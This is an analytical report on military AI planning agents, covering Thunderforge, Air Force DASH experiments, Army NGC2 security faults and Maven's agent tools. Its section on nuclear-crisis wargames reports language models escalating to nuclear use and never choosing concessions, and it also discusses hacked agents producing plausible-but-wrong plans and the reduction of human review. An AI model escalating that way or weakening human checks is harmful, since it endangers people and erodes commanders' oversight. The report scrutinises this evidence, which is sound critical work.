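Scale AI acknowledges some of this in its paper, warning that a hacked agent could generate "plausible-but-wrong" courses of action that people approve under time pressure, and that a convincing written rationale can hide an error. It recommends relying on tests of behavior instead. The paper's best example is a 2020 trial in which a Pentagon office added image recognition to the cameras guarding a perimeter. The software was at least as good as human guards in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The office's instructions allowed half the usual number of guards in good conditions, but recommended the maximum number, and even switching the software off, at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather.

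A planning staff could use a similar warning, for example that the agents handle sea transport well but misjudge port repairs. Scale AI says its planning agents go through scenario-based tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make them fail. No results from those tests appear to be public.

### Agentic warfare and the move "on the loop"

Thunderforge is part of a larger idea that Scale AI calls agentic warfare. Teams of agents would watch for threats, develop responses, test them and carry out some of the steps, while commanders set the goals and answer for the risks. The company expects this to deter enemies, who would know that American forces could decide faster than they could. It compares the advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. (The comparison takes for granted that the extra moves are good ones.)

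The planning agents have a counterpart called Agentic Alerting. When a simple sensor picks up something odd, an agent points a better sensor at it, compares the results with other information and decides how urgently to alert someone. Scale AI wants to eventually join the two products, so that an alert could start planning and simulation before anyone types a request.

The company therefore believes commanders must move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Tadross and Jonker describe a commander in the loop as "manually reviewing every data packet", which they say creates a fatal bottleneck. Few if any headquarters seem to plan a war this way, since commanders already choose among finished options.

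The larger change would be that staff review less of the work between the raw data and the finished options. Whether that is an improvement may depend on how often they catch problems at that stage, such as a broken crane. Scale AI offers no evidence on this.

The paper's strongest examples of machine speed come from air defense, where systems such as Patriot and Aegis can detect and engage missiles faster than any chain of command could respond. That justifies automation when a missile is seconds away, but planners usually have hours or days, even in a crisis. Scale AI itself proposes replacing the distinction between humans "in" and "on" the loop with degrees of delegation. Agents could have wide freedom where an action is urgent, tightly limited or largely reversible. Individual targeting, urban operations and escalatory strategic effects would likely need a direct human decision, "even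 at some cost in tempo". A plan for war with China involves escalation throughout, so by that standard people should keep close control of it.

Indo-Pacific Command makes a similar distinction for weapons. Bob Stephenson, its director of requirements and resources, said in March 2026 that Paparo insists on human agency in offensive weapons but that there is more latitude with defensive ones, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust*.

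Scale AI's most ambitious proposal is the "living plan", which agents would revise continuously as new sensor data arrived. The company says this capability does not exist yet. Continuous revision would complicate approval, because a plan that a commander approved on Monday might have a different route, port and escort by Wednesday. Someone would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and the paper does not propose a rule for this.

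### Exercises and status

Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters and subordinate commands face a simulated enemy. A successful exercise helps those commands earn certification as ready for combat. Stephenson told Defense One in May 2025 that the staff had already run one exercise with online AI tools and would add Thunderforge for modeling, simulation and course-of-action assessment in the second half, due to start the following week.

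That was a plan, but IEEE Spectrum reports that the command did test some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June. This may have been Pacific Sentry, which Defense One also calls a tabletop exercise, but neither publication confirms that. Neither reports what the planners asked, which agents ran, or whether anyone changed a plan because of the agents' criticism.

In January 2026, Scale AI wrote that testing was underway at both commands. Two months later, Stephenson described efforts to build "agentic workflows" that would track a ship's fuel, launchers and weapons together. The published account of his remarks does not mention Thunderforge. By then the command had lost access to Anthropic's Claude and was hurrying to make its systems work with any company's model. In July, *AI Decision Advantage in NATO* (Tadross and Long, 2026) described agentic systems as "already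 piloted in U.S. combatant commands".

*Media Monitor* (2026), an October item on the site Newsroom America that summarizes Breaking Defense, uses the strongest wording, describing agentic AI as "deployed" through Thunderforge and in use for planning and simulation across both commands. But much of the item describes a new Scale AI eBook for senior officers, so the claim may well have come from the company's marketing. None of these accounts calls Thunderforge a program of record. Scale AI wrote in January that moving from pilot to program of record takes two years or more, and that only one major new AI program had done so in nearly a decade.

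### The 36 percent result

The same October item contains the only published measurement of planning agents' performance that anyone has linked to Thunderforge. It reports that planning teams tested independently by "a leading defense research organization" completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

If that holds up, it is a useful result. Mission analysis is tedious, and saving a third of the time without loss of quality would be worth paying for. But the study itself does not appear to be public, and the open accounts leave out nearly everything a reader would need to judge it:

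| Question | What the open accounts give |
|---|---|
| Who ran the study? | An unnamed "leading defense research organization" |
| How many planners took part? | Nothing |
| What did the control groups do? | Nothing about their task, their tools or their experience |
| How did the researchers score quality? | Nothing about the judges, the criteria or whether the judges knew which teams had used AI |
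| Which software did the teams use? | No version; the item does not state that it was Thunderforge |

The eBook may fill some of these gaps. Scale AI offers it through a registration form on a sponsored Defense One page titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The page overstates the claim by applying the 36 percent to "strategic and operational planning time" as a whole, when the figure was for mission analysis, one of seven steps. If mission analysis took a fifth of the total time, cutting it by 36 percent would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent.

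"36 percent faster" could mean that the teams needed 36 percent less time, which would cut a ten-hour job to 6.4 hours, or that they worked at 1.36 times the normal speed, which would cut it to about 7.4 hours.

The missing details could greatly affect what the comparison shows. If the control groups had no AI, it would show the benefit of AI in general, some of which an ordinary chatbot might provide. To show what the agents add, the control groups would need a chatbot. With only a few teams on each side, one unusually good team could produce much of the difference. If the judges looked only at the finished documents, they might have rewarded the smooth but incoherent work that Goodman warned about.

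Small Wars Journal (2026) published a separate experiment in which 14 students carried out mission analysis by the standard Army methods with minimal AI support, while two others built agents on Vantage, a Palantir software platform. Because the setup is public, readers can see that the teams differed in size as well as in software, so a difference in speed might partly reflect how much longer 14 people take to coordinate. Readers cannot make this kind of check on the 36 percent figure, which did not come from this experiment.

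In its January paper, Scale AI sensibly urged the Pentagon to compare planning staffs that use agents with staffs that do not. Publishing the method along with the result would make such a comparison more convincing.

### Language models in nuclear crises

A test of speed and quality might not show whether a model favors certain kinds of options. Some of the evidence on this comes from simulated nuclear crises, which were not designed to test Thunderforge.

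In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. One country had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

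In each turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public statement of intent and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw written descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would push it one to three steps higher, and the opponent would not know it was an accident.

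Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. That count includes every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the actions above that level are threats, so it may include games in which a side threatened the enemy's cities without firing anything. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly less extreme action.

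The lack of concessions is more relevant to planning. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest action models chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 6.9 percent of the time. Threats also did little to calm opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

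GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when games had a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median of its most escalatory actions rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to a level above threatening major cities. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, a staff that tested a planning agent only without time pressure could get a misleading impression of it.

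### Do the games cause the escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Some scenarios also strongly encouraged escalation. The instructions in one stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike, so a model that escalated in that scenario was arguably following its instructions.

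League and Dawson found some support for this explanation in a small experiment. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The countries avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

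League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot determine the cause. Their players also wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, which could have affected the results. Payne's results suggest that the rules alone don't explain the models' behavior, since the models behaved quite differently under the same scoring. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the games without deadlines even as it lost. The most likely explanation is that both the objective and the model matter, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

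If objectives turned out to be the main cause, that would be little comfort for war planning, because a planning staff always has an objective and a planner would normally type it into the system first.

Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a different objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between language models provide data about the models but little about how people would fight. They also suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and there is much less writing about how to back down or accept defeat.

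Their objection is a strong argument against one possible use of Thunderforge. If a language model plays China in an automated wargame, its moves are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, even if the staff runs the game many times. Panda and Reddie see more promise in having models write scenarios, suggest an adversary's likely responses to human players, and sort through the notes afterward.

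The objection is weaker when agents propose options to a staff, because the model's tendencies affect the advice. Payne's models played national leaders, and it is uncertain whether their tendencies would carry over to drafting options for a commander. If they did, the commander might receive three well-tested options for pressing the attack and none for holding back. Running the options through a simulator would not reveal the omission, because each would be physically feasible.

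League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single fixed model and scenario, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. A combatant command could adapt the test to its own planning agents by giving them the same crisis with and without an instruction to win, then counting how many of the options they return involve backing down.

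## Air Force and Army experiments with machine-generated options

The Air Force has published more about its tests of planning software than anyone has about the study behind Thunderforge's 36 percent figure. Since April 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military crews and software work on the same kinds of problems. The crews are battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, so their options cover the next few minutes or hours instead of a whole campaign.

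Companies and a team of military programmers write much of the software during the event, and each tool handles one narrow decision. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 such decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The Air Force plans to use the results to write requirements for single-decision tools.

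### The published numbers

| Run | Participants | Task | Time | Number of options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | US and Canadian battle managers; four companies and a military software team | List the possible, permitted and useful actions toward a unit or object | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Three times as many valid solutions | No percentage; errors "on par with human error" |
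| DASH 2, July 2025 | Air Force battle managers; six companies and a military team | Choose the best available weapon for a known target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | 10, against 3 for people | About 70% for one company's tool; no figure for people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British personnel; six companies and a military team | Build a course of action, including routes, timing and supporting forces | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | No count | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
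| MASH, May 2026 | Air Force and Space Force personnel; six companies and a military team | All three tasks in sequence | One captain's team did five or six taskings in the time one had taken | No count | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Air Force battle managers in a crew with a Space Force leader; several companies | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No figure | No count | No figure |

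Many of these figures come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force wing that helps run the experiments. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) explains that the DASH 1 crews worked through one scenario without software and then a similar one with it. That design is reasonable, but the crews had more practice by the second scenario, which may account for some of the improvement.

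The DASH 2 times and option counts in the table come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads the series, as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The 70 percent figure is from the Air Force's official results, which differ from General Claude's numbers on speed and quantity. His times, which fell from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, amount to a 120-fold speedup, but Col. John Ohlund, the team's director, put it at sixteen-fold. General Claude's option counts, ten against three, amount to roughly a threefold increase, while the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives thirtyfold. An airman who took part told DefenseScoop that the unaided task took about 10 minutes. The officers may have been quoting different measures or different tools.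 A table of results for each tool would settle this, but the Air Force does not appear to have published one.

### How 97 percent and "not viable" can both be right

In September 2025, General Claude told reporters that the software's options weren't "necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suits the weather. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, January 2026) reported the 97 percent result.

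General Claude was describing DASH 2, in which the software chose weapons. The 97 percent figure comes from DASH 3, which had a different task and new software. The official DASH 2 results also included many errors. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, although a single fix would have raised that above 90 percent. The Air Force described the software's errors as comparable to people's, but that may be a low standard, since more than half of the options people produced in DASH 3 failed.

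The comparison in DASH 3 is also lopsided because it sets the best tool's score, 97 percent, against 48 percent for the people as a group. The Air Force did not publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew. It also did not explain how it decided that an option was "viable and tactically valid". Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. Such an option might pass or fail depending on how strict the judge was.

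Ohlund described other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, and the people forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reworked the whole package beforehand, cleaning up the spreadsheets and converting the written guidance into a form its software could use.

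The result is decent evidence that software can help crews with unfamiliar problems, which war may well present, but much weaker evidence that it can help an experienced crew doing a familiar job with its usual data. The experiment used clean, unclassified stand-ins for real weapons data, and someone would have to keep the real data just as clean during a fight. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

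The simulation did not fully include weather either. Henley reports that organizers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. An option that would fail in cloudy conditions could therefore have counted as workable if the organizers did not announce those conditions.

### An option that looks complete

Suppose a surveillance plane's radar finds an enemy missile launcher that wasn't on any target list. (The figures are invented.) The launcher will probably move in 40 minutes, and thick cloud covers the area. Three fighters are available, each flying 8 nautical miles a minute. Within seconds, the software returns three options, each with an aircraft, a weapon, a route and an arrival time.

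| Option | Why it looks good | Why it fails | The check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter A, 120 miles away, with an infrared-guided missile | It arrives first, in 15 minutes | The missile's infrared sensor cannot see the launcher through the cloud | Compare the weapon's sensor with the weather over the target |
| Fighter B, 160 miles away, with a missile that homes in on radar signals | It arrives in 20 minutes with a weapon made for attacking air defenses | The launcher's crew switched off its radar ten minutes ago | Compare the weapon's sensor with the latest report on the target's signals |
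| Fighter C, 200 miles away, with a satellite-guided bomb | It arrives in 25 minutes, and the bomb works through cloud | The fighter cannot get home with its required fuel reserve | Add up the fuel for the whole trip |

Fighter C has too little fuel to fly to the launcher and then land with the required reserve of 3,000 pounds. It starts with 9,000 pounds and burns 15 pounds a mile. The shortfall is easy to miss because the fighter still has 6,000 pounds when it reaches the launcher. But the nearest open base is 250 miles from there, and the flight takes another 3,750 pounds. The fighter would land with 2,250 pounds, 750 short of the reserve.

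A tanker could make this option work. If one can meet the fighter 100 miles from the launcher on the way home, the fighter reaches it with 4,500 pounds of fuel, comfortably above its reserve. General Claude seems to have meant fixes like this when he said that people might need to add "just a little bit more" to make an option viable.

All three checks are lookups or simple arithmetic, and ordinary software could run them before a person saw anything, but only if it had the data. A tool with no weather feed cannot rule out Fighter A and will present that option no differently from a good one. General Claude gave almost the same example from DASH 2, an infrared weapon proposed for cloudy conditions, and said the two-week schedule had left too little time to build in checks.

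People can catch such mistakes too, but that takes time. If a battle manager needs 30 seconds to check an option, reviewing ten takes five minutes. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is some 300 per problem, which would take two and a half hours to check. In practice a battle manager would look at the top few, so the software's ranking would determine most of what a person considered. It would be better to measure how long it takes after a problem appears for someone to check and accept an option than how long the software takes to generate one.

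The reviewer also has to know enough to spot the mistake. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programs, wants to start with tasks narrow enough that operators have a good intuition for the right answer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. But DASH 2 included Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he found the software valuable because he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. It can suggest a satellite where he would have thought of a plane, but his lack of training also makes him less likely to notice when the satellite is the wrong choice.

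### Linking the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three DASH tasks in an experiment called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support the best matches needed. Different companies supplied the tools, and the Air Force Research Laboratory built an orchestrator to pass data between them (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

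Linking tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. A later tool might repair an earlier mistake, for example by adding a tanker, but it might also build a detailed plan around the wrong weapon.

Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now do five or six in that time. His estimate is more useful than a figure for generating options alone because it covers the whole job. But it is one person's account, and his team had gained a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

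Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* reports that the next DASH, in July, again asked teams to automate recommendations for action against targets and generate courses of action. Henley writes in the same article that the laboratory's software displayed measurements from each trial as it ran. The Air Force therefore has data on how crews performed with and without the tools, but its announcement did not include the share of options that were workable.

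Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* called the DASH 1 software an agent because it acts without waiting for a prompt, but that alone does not meet the definition used here. The DASH 2 tools look more like optimizers than agents, meaning software that scores many combinations against a goal and ranks them. When a tasking order appeared, the software produced a ranked list, often with reasons, and a battle manager chose from it. The DASH 1 tools seem to have worked similarly, recommending actions within limits such as the rules of engagement.

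DASH 3 is harder to classify because the Air Force has not published the designs. Ohlund mentioned the risk that language models would misunderstand military jargon, which suggests that some teams used them. MASH orchestrated three tasks, but their sequence was fixed in advance. The public descriptions do not present any of these tools mainly as a chat interface.

In all five experiments, people made the final choice, and any attack they approved took place only in a simulation. In a real operation, some approvals would have to come from higher up. Ohlund noted that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare the options for a commander who has that authority.

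### The Army's command software in the field

The Army has tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) in the field with tanks, jammers and live artillery. NGC2 replaces separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with applications that share data. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has used it in exercises since September 2025. The 25th Infantry Division is testing its own version. By summer 2026, the 4th Infantry Division's platform had more than 40 applications built around Lattice, Anduril software that is also used against drones, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

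The Army uses AI for several tasks in these exercises. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes how the division at Fort Carson trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, while the commander decides whether to order a fire mission. These models perform target recognition and are not agents. Other AI tools sort incoming data for the staff. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) also describes AI used to predict supply needs and plan missions in real time, but does not explain how the planning tools work.

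Below the division staff, a forward observer, who spots targets for the artillery, enters information on a handheld device. Software passes it to the division's shared map and to the Artillery Execution Suite, an application for managing fire missions. A fire support officer then sends the mission to the guns. The suite appears to be mainly workflow software with some automated calculation.

Clearing a strike means checking that the airspace, the soldiers on the ground and the weapon are ready. This used to take as long as 20 minutes. Maj. Walt Ange, who heads the division's airspace cell, told The Washington Times (2025) that it now took seconds. That would matter a great deal against a launcher that is about to move, but the check relies on current positions. Ange's account does not cover what happens if a squad's tablet loses its connection, when the map may show where the squad was ten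 minutes ago and a quick check could clear a strike on the wrong side of a hill.

Connections failed during a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, and some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, Axios reports. Others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets. An earlier version required troops to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to change it so that soldiers only had to log in once.

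The Army had prepared for lost connections. In Ivy Sting 4, part of a separate exercise series the division ran before Fort Irwin, organizers cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud and had it find a simulated jammer without a satellite feed. The squadron's commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Scott, told Defense One (2026) that it could still track the battle and carry out its tasks. He did not say which AI tools, if any, kept working. Some vehicles carry computers that run applications locally, but Col. Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI project, said computing power "down at the foxhole" was far more limited than at the strategic level.

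Soldiers quoted in *US Army Soldiers Say AI Can't Be Poured on Warfighting Tech* (2026) expected to double-check the software's output before deciding whether to pursue a strike. They described agents partly as a future technology that might one day mentor younger troops. The published accounts of the exercises do not identify a tool that clearly meets the definition of an agent.

### Security faults and fixes

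On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo that harshly criticized the early NGC2 prototype and called for treating it as a "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," the memo said, according to *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, which summarizes the reporting, lists the main faults: any authorized user could reach all the data, the system kept no activity log, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. An enemy who got in might have stayed undetected.

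These faults would undermine AI recommendations even if the models were excellent. An intruder with full access could move a friendly unit on the map or remove a target from a list, and a commander reviewing a nominated target would see only the altered data. Without a log, nobody could trace the change afterward.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that many issues took only days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, The Sunday Guardian reported. Anduril called the memo outdated, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. These assurances come from the organizations responsible for the system, and the Army does not appear to have published a retest of each fault.

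Later exercises tested security more rigorously. In May 2026 a red team attacked the division's units with cyber and electronic warfare, and Army Cyber Command has also assessed the platform's defenses. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The earlier system kept no record of activity, which would have made such a response very difficult.

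The software keeps changing, which makes any single test less informative. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said vendors were often fixing code "in almost real time", according to the U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*. Fast fixes help, but each can introduce a new fault. In July 2026 the Army declared the ten-month prototyping effort over and planned to begin wider delivery with I Corps headquarters later that year. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

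### AI on both sides of a wargame

The Air Force also wants AI to play both its own side and the enemy's in wargames. On November 30, 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said that the tools the department uses to explore American courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side", meaning the enemy's. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also describes a request to industry from a year earlier for agents to represent "every entity" in a game. The agents would react on their own in real time and play against people, alongside them or against each other.

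Such players could be full agents, but so far they are only planned. Niewood suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help simulate the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that current games represent poorly.

Using the same tools for both sides makes preparation easier, but it could produce a simulated enemy that plans like an American staff. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do" and said the Air Force was working with intelligence agencies to understand how. The simulation would be difficult to check. China has not recently fought a major regional war, so there is little to compare a simulated Chinese commander with, and the escalation studies found that different models behave differently under the same rules.

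GenWar is a chat interface from a Johns Hopkins laboratory that has connected language models to a military simulator. A user describes a scenario in plain English, and a language model turns it into settings for the simulator in minutes, a job that can take specialists a month or more. The user still has to check those settings.

The other tool, SAGE, replaces some or all of the human players with language models, which can act as national leaders, their advisers or the referee. It can run hundreds of games in days. These players resemble agents more closely, although it is unclear from the public description whether they choose their own tools. James Miller, an assistant director at the laboratory, admitted that games without people currently tend "to go off the rails", Breaking Defense reported, but he thinks even the strange outcomes can give a human user something to think about. Nobody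 has to approve the moves in such a game, so any human check comes afterward, when someone decides which results to take seriously.

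## Agent features in the Maven Smart System

Unlike the Air Force's experiments, in which every attack was simulated, the Maven Smart System has helped American forces strike thousands of real targets, including in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. It also has tools for building agents, but most of what it does requires neither an agent nor a language model.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with software that interprets drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, soon became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System, a platform often called simply Maven, grew out of the project, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

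### What each layer does

Computer vision is Maven's oldest layer. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone imagery for objects of interest and draw a yellow box around each one. The military has far more imagery than people could look at. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

A data-fusion layer puts those detections on a shared map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024, the version of Maven used by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* (2026) explains how the company's commercial platform does this. An "object layer" called the Ontology sits on top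 of the raw data and represents a truck or a building as a single object, to which the software can attach a photograph, a radar track and a written report. Blaze Media describes a similar "Maven Ontology" in the military version. This makes searching much easier, but if the record for a building is ten years out of date, every tool that uses the object works from the same outdated information.

Once someone has picked a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The algorithm resembles the weapon-matching tools in the Air Force's second DASH experiment.

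Language models were the last of these features to be added to Maven. Palantir connects them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and in November 2024 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks through the same platform. Users can type questions in ordinary language, have documents summarized and build agents. Without a language model, Maven can still find a truck, show it on the map and rank the aircraft that could strike it, so Maven's use in a strike does not show that a language model was involved.

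### From detection to strike assessment

The Pentagon's public demonstrations follow a target through most of the targeting cycle. The table takes the sequence that CSIS describes and applies it to a truck carrying a missile launcher.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Computer vision finds the truck in a video feed and puts a box around it | Nothing |
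| Validate | The map shows the label alongside other data on the area | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Select the target | The interface keeps the detection available for action | Chooses the truck as a target |
| Match a weapon | An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other assets, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares the options |
| Select the weapon | The interface records the choice | Picks one option |
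| Order the strike | The order goes out through the same interface | Gives the order |
| Assess | Drone or satellite feeds show the result | Judges whether the strike worked |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Eliminating that copying is an improvement because people can mistype coordinates.

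No step in the demonstrated sequence requires an agent, because the steps run in a fixed order and a person has to act before the sequence can move from one stage to the next. The person validates the label, selects the target and the weapon, and gives the order.

The criteria in the demonstration are also narrow. Time, distance and fuel help determine which aircraft can reach the truck, but not whether the truck is really a launcher or who is standing next to it. If the truck has been mislabeled, a good ranking still gets a weapon to it sooner.

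Approval can lead to firing more directly than in the Pentagon's demonstrations. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports on conversations between Janes, the defense publisher, and Palantir representatives in May 2026. The representatives described a setup in which a person approves a target and the software handles the remaining steps that connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

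Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defense business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the company can adapt the system to provide as much automation as a military wants, within legal limits. These were the seller's statements about its own platform, and some concerned European forces, so they do not establish that American units use Maven this way. They suggest, however, that the customer largely decides how many steps involve a human.

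### The language-model tools

CSIS found four relevant tools in Palantir's documentation. Palantir has also shown more ambitious uses in public demonstrations, which are easy to confuse with the documented tools.

| Tool or feature | What Palantir says it does | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Agent Studio | Gives users interactive assistants with access to their organization's information and tools | Product documentation; no detailed account of an assistant in operational use |
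| Maven Threads | Performs tasks and analyses on documents that a user uploads | Product documentation; press reports describe similar work without naming the tool |
| Maven Logic | Lets users build, test and release language-model functions without writing code | Product documentation |
| Machine-assisted disclosure | Tracks the rules for sharing intelligence with foreign partners, processes requests and sends out releasable material | Product documentation, which lists it as a baseline capability |
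| Assistant that proposes courses of action and helps carry them out | Answers questions about a battle, offers plans and starts parts of the chosen one | A 2023 demonstration of planned capabilities |
| Agents that work with outside detections | Answer questions about objects found by other companies' software and recommend next steps | Examples in a March 2026 Palantir blog post |

Documentation shows that a feature is part of the product, but not that anyone relies on it. There is much stronger evidence that military staff use language models somewhere in Maven. In July 2025 the CDAO announced that it was providing generative models through the platform. In a sworn statement to a federal court in June 2026, Stanley said that Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.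 Stanley put the daily total at up to six million pages, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much useful work that much text represents, because an agent that rereads a 50-page document at each of ten steps processes 500 pages to answer one question. Stanley also did not break the total down by task or tool.

Agent Studio comes closest to offering true agents. An assistant asked which launchers have moved since yesterday might search the Ontology for launchers, compare two days of detections, discard those with poor images and draft a list. If it can search again when the first search returns too little, it is an agent. If it runs one fixed query and summarizes the result, it is closer to a chat assistant with a database attached. Palantir's description covers both kinds of assistant.

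From Palantir's description, Threads seems to be mostly a document assistant. Users build functions in Logic, such as one that extracts every place name from a report. Such a function is not an agent, but an agent could use it as a tool. Logic requires no code, so an officer who has never written software could release a function to colleagues, which would make testing very important. Palantir's commercial platform includes a testing framework called Evals. How often military users run such tests on what they build in Maven is not public.

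Machine-assisted disclosure may have unusually broad power to act. Sharing intelligence with an ally normally involves a slow review of what that country may see. Palantir describes a portal that includes a language-model-powered library of the rules and "auto-disseminates" releasable products to partners' networks. A clerk who asks the model about a rule can check its answer against the original text, but nobody can reliably get back a file that the software sends to the wrong country. The word "releasable" suggests that someone clears the material first, but the published description does not explain who does so or whether the language model contributes to the decision.

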